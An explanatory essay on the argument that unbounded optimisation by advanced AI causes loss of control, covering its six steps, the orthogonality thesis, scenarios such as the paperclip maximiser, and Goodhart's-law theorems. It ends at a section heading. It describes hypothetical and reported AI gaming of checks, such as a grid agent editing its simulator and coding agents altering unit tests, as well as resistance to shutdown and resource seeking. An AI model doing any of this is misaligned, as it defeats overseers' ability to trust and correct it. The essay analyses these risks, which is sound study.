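# The argument that unbounded optimisation by advanced AI leads to catastrophic loss of control

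## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The argument from unbounded optimisation is one of the best-known reasons for thinking advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster. It concerns a system that is very good at achieving goals and pursues one goal without limit. The people who choose the goal leave out some of the things they care about, so the system sacrifices those things whenever doing so brings it closer to the goal. It gathers resources and power, because these help with almost any goal, and it treats human attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles. If it is capable enough to overcome those attempts, people lose control of it, perhaps for good. The system need not malfunction, be conscious or bear anyone ill will.

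### The main terms

An *objective* is what designers set or train a system to achieve. They often write it as a score for the system to maximise. What they really want is usually hard to measure, so they give the system a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, the owners of a video site may want satisfied viewers but train their recommendation software to maximise clicks.

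A *maximiser* is an agent that picks whichever available action has the highest expected score on its objective. If U(o) is the score of an outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to that outcome, then the expected score of a is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all possible outcomes. Anything that doesn't affect U has no weight in the choice. The rule also has no threshold for "good enough", so a maximiser picks an action that scores slightly higher even if it is ruinous in some way that U does not measure. Actual systems search only some of the possible actions, and *optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores. Choosing the best of ten billion actions applies much more of it than choosing the best of ten.

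*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its designers or users intended. The term covers failures that are far from catastrophic, such as a chatbot that flatters people to earn good ratings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the argument, objects that the usual definitions count any unintended or undesirable goal as misaligned, which is too weak to support a conclusion about the fate of humanity. The paper also describes a stronger notion, "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives significantly less weight than it should to the badness of people losing their power.

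*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates catastrophic results of a badly specified objective from merely disappointing ones. Its two reference points are the value people would get if nobody deployed the system and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second is typically far lower. The paper treats a catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that past human activity has built up.

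Three more terms describe the relation between people and the system. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. A system can lack corrigibility without causing loss of control, for example if it resists shutdown inside a sealed laboratory but its operators can still cut the power. Loss of control can also occur without disempowerment. A runaway trading program could escape its owners' control for an afternoon and do serious damage, but humanity would still be able to decide its own future.

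### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Unbounded optimisation is the pursuit of a goal with no level that counts as enough and no built-in limit on resources, side effects or time. The term covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others. The score may have no ceiling, as when the goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The task may set no limit on the resources the system uses or the side effects it causes. It may also have no end date, so that a gain in a million years still counts. These are properties of the task, but the system's optimisation pressure may also be unlimited, meaning that it keeps searching for better plans as far as its computing power allows.

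A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), shows how a goal with a bounded score can still lead an agent to seek resources without bound. Suppose an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If it is 99.9 per cent sure after its first count, its expected score is 0.999. A second round of checks might raise that to 0.9999, and a third might raise it slightly more. If using resources doesn't lower its score and it has no better use for its time, another check is always better than stopping, so it keeps acquiring materials and energy to run more of them. A penalty for using resources, or an instruction to stop at 99.9 per cent, would change the calculation.

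### Constraints inside and outside the objective

People can restrain a system by writing a constraint into its objective or by imposing one from outside, with a locked door, a firewall or an off switch. These two kinds of constraint affect a maximiser very differently.

An outside constraint limits which actions a system can take without changing how they are scored. Suppose a delivery company's scheduling system earns points for parcels delivered, and engineers fit speed limiters to the vans. The system would still score higher if the vans went faster, so if it gained a way to get the limiters removed, such as control over the maintenance schedule, it would have a reason to use it. A constraint inside the objective changes the score itself. If the company subtracts enough points for speeding, driving faster no longer raises the score, and the system gains nothing by removing the limiters.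 The remaining weakness is how the penalty is defined. If it depends on what the vans' speed log records, the system can avoid the penalty by falsifying the log while the vans still speed.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, discussed two ways designers might try to stop an AI from modifying itself. If they put barriers around its code, he argued, a capable system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve". If they give it a revulsion against changing its own code, it may build separate agents to run the altered computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old and change that. Omohundro concluded that both approaches were hopeless. Barriers fail because the system is capable enough to get past them, whereas the revulsion fails because it 
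covers only editing the code and not other ways to get the same result. A better-worded aversion might therefore work where no barrier would, if designers can find the right wording.

### The six steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The objective leaves out something people value. Designers cannot list everything that matters, and a proxy objective omits most of it.
2. Hard pursuit of the objective damages what it leaves out. This is a claim about strong optimisation pressure; mild pressure on the same objective may do a lot of good.
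3. Resources and power serve almost any goal. Agents with very different goals would therefore seek some of the same means, a claim that goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
4. Human oversight lowers the expected score. People who can correct or stop the system might do so, and it would then achieve less of its present goal.
5. The system really does pursue its goal without an internal limit. Steps 2 to 4 describe how a maximiser would behave, and this step adds that people will build something close enough to one.
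6. The system can prevail, and the result is lasting. It has to overcome human resistance, and people have to be unable to recover afterwards.

The conclusion depends on all six steps, so rejecting any one of them is enough to break the argument. That would not show that advanced AI is safe, since people might lose control of it in some other way. Someone who gave each step a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the whole chain about 26 per cent.

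It also matters whether a step in the argument is about what could happen or what probably will. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about a system's alignment. Its discussion allows for an optimistic reading, in which the model proves that catastrophic proxy objectives exist but doesn't establish how likely anyone is to choose one. Much of the older literature has a similar gap between possibility and likelihood.

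### The orthogonality thesis

The argument relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is a reply to the objection that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would notice that its goal was foolish and drop it.

Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny when intelligence is defined this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, illustrates it with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without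 some desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that view. He argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Bostrom is also explicit that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but it gives no reason to expect any particular system to have a bad goal. Any such reason has to come from the difficulty of specifying goals and from how people actually build AI.

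Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality claim relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. If "intelligence" has the general meaning throughout, orthogonality looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superior intellect should be able to do so too. The danger looks doubtful if the instrumental meaning is used throughout, because a program that is superhuman at the board game Go has no knowledge of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could recognise this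 would not also recognise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He grants that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. An agent that exists to win at Go will ask which goal leads to more wins, and the answer will nearly always be its present one. An exception is when a stronger agent threatens or bribes it into changing. The agent can entertain the thought that some things matter more than Go, but it will find that thought false by its own standard.

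Häggström concedes that the reply fails if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover, and if discovering it compels the agent to obey. He is sceptical of this demanding form of moral realism, and adds that such a morality might not favour human survival.

Häggström has the stronger argument on the charge of ambiguity. An agent that considers the power supply as well as the Go board is considering more means to its goal, and this doesn't force it to judge its goals by a new standard. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage. But Häggström's reply assumes an agent with a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. Häggström suggests that people reconsider their goals partly because they have no clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any. AI systems that come out of training similarly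 muddled might reconsider their goals too, so the objection remains as a doubt about step 5.

### Where the argument came from

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gave an early account of how this could happen. Wiener rejected the view that a machine can only do what people have put into it and so must stay under their command. Programs that learned to play checkers were already beating the people who wrote them, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory, and that won on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning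 that production should have stopped six months earlier. These examples contain steps 1 and 2 of the argument but not steps 3 and 4, since Wiener's machines do not resist anyone and people fail to stop them because they react too slowly.

The idea of an AI resisting correction came later, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which fights any attempt to change that goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year, argued more generally that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals and to acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's 2012 paper presented orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the two halves of one argument, and his book *Superintelligence*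 (2014) brought that argument to a wide audience.

Russell put the argument in engineering terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and the article based on it, he blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He wants engineers to replace that model altogether.

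The most prominent defenders today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In a blog post about the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the orthogonality thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of their case. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes further than most earlier versions of the argument by claiming that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It argues separately that such systems will very probably be goal-oriented, that they will very probably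 have the wrong goals, and that wrong goals in such a system would be lethal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are among the critics who complain that the argument has no agreed text to answer, and they regard Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one.

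## The scenarios used to argue it

Most people first hear the argument as a story in which somebody gives a powerful machine a goal that sounds harmless, and the machine destroys everything else in pursuing it. Writers have told such stories about computers since at least 1960, and different stories illustrate different parts of the argument.

### Literal wishes

Wiener's 1960 article recalls the folk tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away. The broom does what he asked, and he is close to drowning by the time the master returns. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. Wiener observed that the magic in these tales is literal-minded, and he expected learning machines to be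 literal-minded too.

Yudkowsky's blog post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives a modern version in which a device with no mind grants the wish. The imaginary device keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner, whose mother is inside a burning building, asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body clear. Adding "alive" to the wish would rule out that outcome but still allow her to land with terrible injuries.

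The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, cited the same old tales. He expected people to stop writing programs in detail and instead convey what they wanted, through gestures and examples, to programs able to understand intentions. The more freedom people leave such a program in choosing its methods, he warned, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He also thought people's goals were ambiguous to begin with, a difficulty the fables miss, even though people like to think they know what they want and merely can't express it. If he was right, there may be no complete wish to write down. He worried most about a program that makes itself steadily more powerful, because a slight carelessness in its design could then put its goals ahead of people's.

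### Machines that want more resources

Minsky's most famous scenario reached print through other people. The 2003 edition of a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with suggesting that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build bigger supercomputers. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* reproduces the engineer Eric Drexler's recollection of a conversation around 1990, in which Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

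This scenario is a useful example because its goal, finding a proof, doesn't refer to the physical world. Finding a proof still requires computation, which uses matter and energy, and nobody asking for one would think to specify that the oceans should be left in place.

In Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from his 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, which then converts the Earth, and more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the idea to an earlier mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. He has since said he meant that people give the system a reasonable goal, but its internal processes settle on a different one that is worthless to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. Many readers instead took the story to be about people who ask for the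 wrong thing. More careful instructions would prevent the disaster on that reading, but not on Yudkowsky's, because there the instructions never become the system's goal.

Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Playing chess uses few resources, and all the danger in this example comes from what the robot does to keep playing.

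In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. People really have this goal, and the request seems fair when cancer kills a person every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. In the Alignment Forum entry's cruder version, the system eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone. Russell's version is harder to dismiss because his system is doing recognisable medical research and may well find the cure.

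### The electricity grid

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example much closer to current practice. A power company puts a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, in charge of the code that manages its grid. The agent's score depends on how many outages occur and on whether the code passes the company's periodic simulation tests of performance and risk.

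Most of the outages are protective shutdowns, in which the control software cuts the power because a sensor reading has crossed a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns and its score goes up. It also has to keep passing the simulation tests, so it modifies the simulator. The grid now runs closer to its physical limits, and the company can no longer rely on the tests to detect this. Each step has raised the risk of a catastrophic blackout without lowering the agent's score.

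Suppose the grid has 100 outages a year, and looser thresholds would cut that to 30 but add a 2 per cent chance each year of a nationwide blackout. If the agent loses one point for every outage, and a nationwide blackout counts as one outage, loosening the thresholds saves it 70 points a year and loses it an expected 0.02. The agent would leave the thresholds alone only if the company counted a nationwide blackout as more than 3,500 ordinary outages.

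Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once somebody has spotted it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they support this with a theorem about how much information a safe objective must contain. They also stress that the danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as its human managers had it, and one that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

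The example depends on the agent having permission to edit both the thresholds and the simulator. A sensible company might keep the simulator on a separate system that the agent can't reach, but this external constraint would hold only against an agent that couldn't get around it. A blackout can also kill many people without being permanent, since engineers could restore the power and switch the agent off.

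The table compares the scenarios with the six steps of the argument: (1) the objective leaves something out, (2) pursuing the objective hard damages what was left out, (3) resources and power help achieve almost any goal, (4) oversight lowers the expected score, (5) the system has no internal limit, and (6) the system prevails and the result is lasting.

| Scenario | Steps it illustrates | Steps it assumes |
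|---|---|---|
| Enchanted broom | 1 and 2 | 5 (6 is absent, since the master returns) |
| Riemann hypothesis machine | 1, 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 |
| Chess robot | 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 (6 is left open) |
| Cancer cure | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 |
| Electricity grid | 1 and 2, and 4 on a small scale | 5 (6 is absent) |

Step 5 is in the right-hand column for every scenario. Each scenario starts with a machine that pursues its goal without limit, and none includes a reason to think that anyone will build one.

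### The Riemann hypothesis after November 2026

The problem in Minsky's scenario, the Riemann hypothesis, now has a proof found with AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026, having used the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. Nothing happened like the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, where the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible.

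The actual work looked more like a collaboration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's announcement. In it, Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, a combination of two ideas from a simplified setting, and says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

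An earlier failure makes a better comparison with Minsky's machine. In August 2026 Anthropic described how a member of staff had told a research version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude didn't succeed, but it made progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of those zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. At this point in Minsky's story, the machine concludes that its computers are inadequate and goes looking for more, whereas Claude's attempt ended with a partial result and a write-up.

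A system can be good enough at mathematics to help prove the Riemann hypothesis without pursuing the proof at any cost. Such ability therefore doesn't require a relentless maximiser, which counts against step 5, at least for systems like Claude. Nobody ran a relentless maximiser, so this doesn't show what one would do. Even a true maximiser might have left the planet alone if the computers it already had were enough to find the proof, although it could still have reason to acquire more to double-check the result, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips.

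Others take the proof as a warning. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including the work of improving AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Häggström has a similar fear because he thinks mathematical ability has a lot in common with ability at AI research. Williams allows that this ability may not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That dispute is about how soon AI could overpower people, which belongs to step 6. On balance, the proof makes step 6 look more plausible and step 5 less so.

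### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

A common objection to these stories is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that nobody wanted it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and weighing conflicting goals, and that engineers could hardly forget to build in these abilities. He also doubts that people able to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who gave a 2024 talk on what she calls the "dumb superintelligence" myth, has argued that human intelligence is tightly integrated and that nobody can therefore assume that removing common sense and values would leave a superhuman planner.

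Pinker was writing before modern chatbots, but the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) could point to actual systems. They argued that language models show a good grasp of morality, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded request. David Thorstad takes up this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He tried Russell's scenario on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

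Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand an intention without being moved by it. In a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies ever having claimed that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He meant that it would be hard to make it *want* the right things. People, too, often understand intentions without being moved by them. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes very well, and a good tax adviser knows what a law was for and how to get round it.

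The reply is logically correct and is enough to answer Pinker. It applies the orthogonality thesis to human wishes. A paperclip maximiser could know that its makers regretted its goal and still pursue it.

The argument is harder to make for language models. They acquire their understanding of people and much of their behaviour from the same human writing, and they have to interpret the goals that users give them, which are sentences, before they can act. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that it had a single aim, developers had already trained it to respond helpfully and decently. It interpreted his sentence as a decent person would, and did not become a maximiser of cancer cures. The literal-minded genie is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot responds to a careless request.

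But a system's goals can also come from training, in which developers score what a model does and reinforce whatever scores well. If they trained a system for long enough on how fast it cured cancer, they would reinforce any method that scored well, including methods the system could correctly predict they would hate. GPT-4o's refusal is no evidence about a system trained this way. It was also only an answer to a leading question. Thorstad himself notes, in discussing why bad goals are hard to detect, that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

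There is already some sign that an AI can understand what people want and still not do it. Marklund and colleagues compare their grid agent's tampering with recent reports of coding agents that raised their benchmark scores by modifying unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers use to see whether code works. A model that can write software can almost certainly explain what a unit test is for, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood the programmers.

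The objection therefore works against scenarios in which the machine takes its instructions too literally, and it gives some reason to expect language models to act on what people mean. But a model's grasp of human intentions is less reassuring the more its developers reward measured results in training.

### What a thought experiment can establish

Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser are counterexamples to the plausible beliefs that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless and that only a malicious or broken machine could be dangerous. One coherent story is enough to show that such a belief doesn't hold for every possible machine.

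These scenarios can't show how likely the disaster is, because their author picks a goal that will go wrong and gives the machine whatever abilities the plot requires. Bostrom has said that he doesn't expect the paperclip scenario itself to come true. Arguments over individual scenarios also tend to stall. A sceptic can prevent the disaster in any of them by adding a line to the goal ("and don't give anyone tumours"), and a defender can answer with a new disaster that the extra line doesn't prevent. To make progress, the defender has to show that incomplete goals generally go wrong when a system pursues them hard enough.

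## How hard pursuit of an incomplete objective destroys what it leaves out

Step 2 of the argument is that a system pursuing an incomplete objective hard enough will damage whatever the objective omits. For example, suppose people have 100 hectares of land, with x hectares under crops and y under forest, and they value the combination at ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the first hectares of forest matter much more than later ones. A capable system manages the land, and its proxy objective counts only x.

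| Crops (x) | Forest (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

If the land starts out mostly forested, the system benefits people at first. True value rises to its maximum of 7.82 when the land is split evenly between crops and forest. Beyond that point true value falls, but the proxy score keeps rising as before, so the system has no reason to stop at 50 hectares. Going from 99 hectares of crops to 99.99 raises the proxy score by 1 per cent and lowers true value by 4.6 points. Each further hundredfold cut in the forest lowers true value by about the same amount while adding very little cropland, so true value falls without limit. A maximiser makes all of these cuts because forest has no weight in its score.

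The unlimited loss comes from the logarithm. If people valued the land at √x + √y instead, an even split would be worth 14.1 and a world with no forest would be worth 10, so they could lose at most 29 per cent. Losing golf courses may be like that, whereas losing breathable air is much closer to the logarithmic case. The danger of leaving something out of the objective depends on how bad things get when it runs out.

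### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, in any physically possible way, until its proxy score approaches the maximum possible.

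Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level of an omitted attribute may be tolerable.

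The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimisation of any incomplete proxy to eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can itself fall low enough. The condition is that, for every utility level, the feasible states that reach it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. The land example satisfies the condition if the attributes are ln x and ln y, which have no lowest value.

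Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Designers put the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The result is a bad recommender, but the loss is modest rather than catastrophic because the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy adds its two scores together, the system ends with a utility of about 14, compared with a best possible total of 20.

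The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, but some valued things support each other. If the crops needed bees that lived in the forest, a crop maximiser would keep some forest, but only as much as the crops needed, and only until it found a way to pollinate them with fewer resources. This protection gets weaker as the system becomes more capable.

It also assumes that the proxy ignores at least one attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* reports an objection from a 2026 review by Neth, who argues that proxies which respond to every attribute, but more simply than people do, deserve just as much study. The objection has force. Suppose the land manager's proxy is ln x + 0.01 ln y, which gives forest only 1 per cent of its proper weight. The system then settles on about 99 hectares of crops and 1 of forest, and further optimisation never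 takes the true value below about 4.6. However, the proxy x + 0.01y also responds to forest, and it is highest when there is no forest at all. A proxy that includes every attribute is therefore still dangerous if it does not give more weight to an attribute as it becomes scarcer.

An agent can also cause a catastrophe by misjudging a single state of the world. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent's values match theirs in the first three cases, but it gives the crash a value of 1 and so will choose it. More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, there is a catastrophic proxy for their values that misjudges only one state, however many states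 there are. The theorem doesn't show that such an error is likely. But average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because a maximiser would choose the one state in a million that it wrongly rated best, which an agent picking at random would almost never do.

### Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive remedies. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed, and the difficulty of listing them was the original problem.

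Another remedy is for the person to inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the first inspection, so the only safe choice would be never to start it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into the proxy. The person can then guarantee steady improvement by always giving the robot a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. With 99 hectares of crops and one of forest, an extra hectare of forest is worth roughly 99 times as much as an extra hectare of crops, so the person would switch the proxy to forest. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

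The interactive remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its proxy. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against leaving a powerful optimiser to pursue a fixed, incomplete objective, but a much weaker one against systems that people keep correcting.

### Goodhart's law

Outside AI, measures have long tended to fail once people aim for them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

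*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four ways, distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, that optimising a measure can fail to advance the goal it stands for. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scorers also selects for errors that happened to raise their scores. In the extremal variant, a relationship between measure and goal that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal.

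El-Mhamdi and Hoang formalise Goodhart's law by writing the measure as the true goal plus an error. They then ask what happens to the goal as someone selects an ever smaller share of candidates, such as research papers, plans or trained AI models, with the highest measured scores. The answer depends on the tails of the goal and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a light tail because nobody is ten times the average height, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people are a million times richer than average.

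Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has light tails. Each then contributes a fixed share of a very high score. If the goal's variance is four times the error's, the goal accounts for about 80 per cent of an extreme score, so it keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Now suppose that the goal can't exceed 1 and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. The top scorers are then the candidates with extremely large errors, and the goal no longer keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

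| Case | What happens to true value under ever harder optimisation | A setting that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | It keeps rising, although the score becomes a poor guide to which top candidate is better | Goal and error both normal |
| Weak | It levels off below its maximum | Goal with an upper limit, error with an exponential tail |
| Strong | It rises, then falls | Goal with an upper limit, independent error with a power-law tail |
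| Catastrophic | It falls without limit | Error with its heaviest tail where the true value is worst |

The terms vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the last case "infinite". Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, 2025).

Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, the strong case can be milder than its name suggests. When the goal is bounded and the error is independent of it, the goal falls only to its average across the candidates before selection. Optimising then leaves people no better or worse off, on average, than picking a candidate at random.

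The goal can fall without limit only if the measure's error depends on the goal's level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally reliable everywhere. But worse outcomes have errors with heavier tails. Selecting hard for a high score then favours the worst outcomes, because they produce the most extreme overestimates. AI systems could easily create such a dependence. A system that tampers with its own sensors, for example, gets a very high score when that score no longer reflects what is going on.

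In a simulation from the same paper, a recommender is tuned using a model of its user that underestimates how much past content shifts the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure being optimised and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score gets 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting gets 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the setting with the best measured score can do very badly on the goal even when the two are well correlated overall.

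Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence between the goal and the error more generally. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome remains benign whatever the correlation between them. In their heavy-tailed example, however, large errors coincide with low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum of zero, faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a tail parameter of 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. With a parameter of 5, which gives a lighter tail, doubling it cuts the expected goal to about a sixteenth. A lighter-tailed error therefore can't be assumed to be safer without knowing how it relates to the goal.

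### Is the strong case a plausible default?

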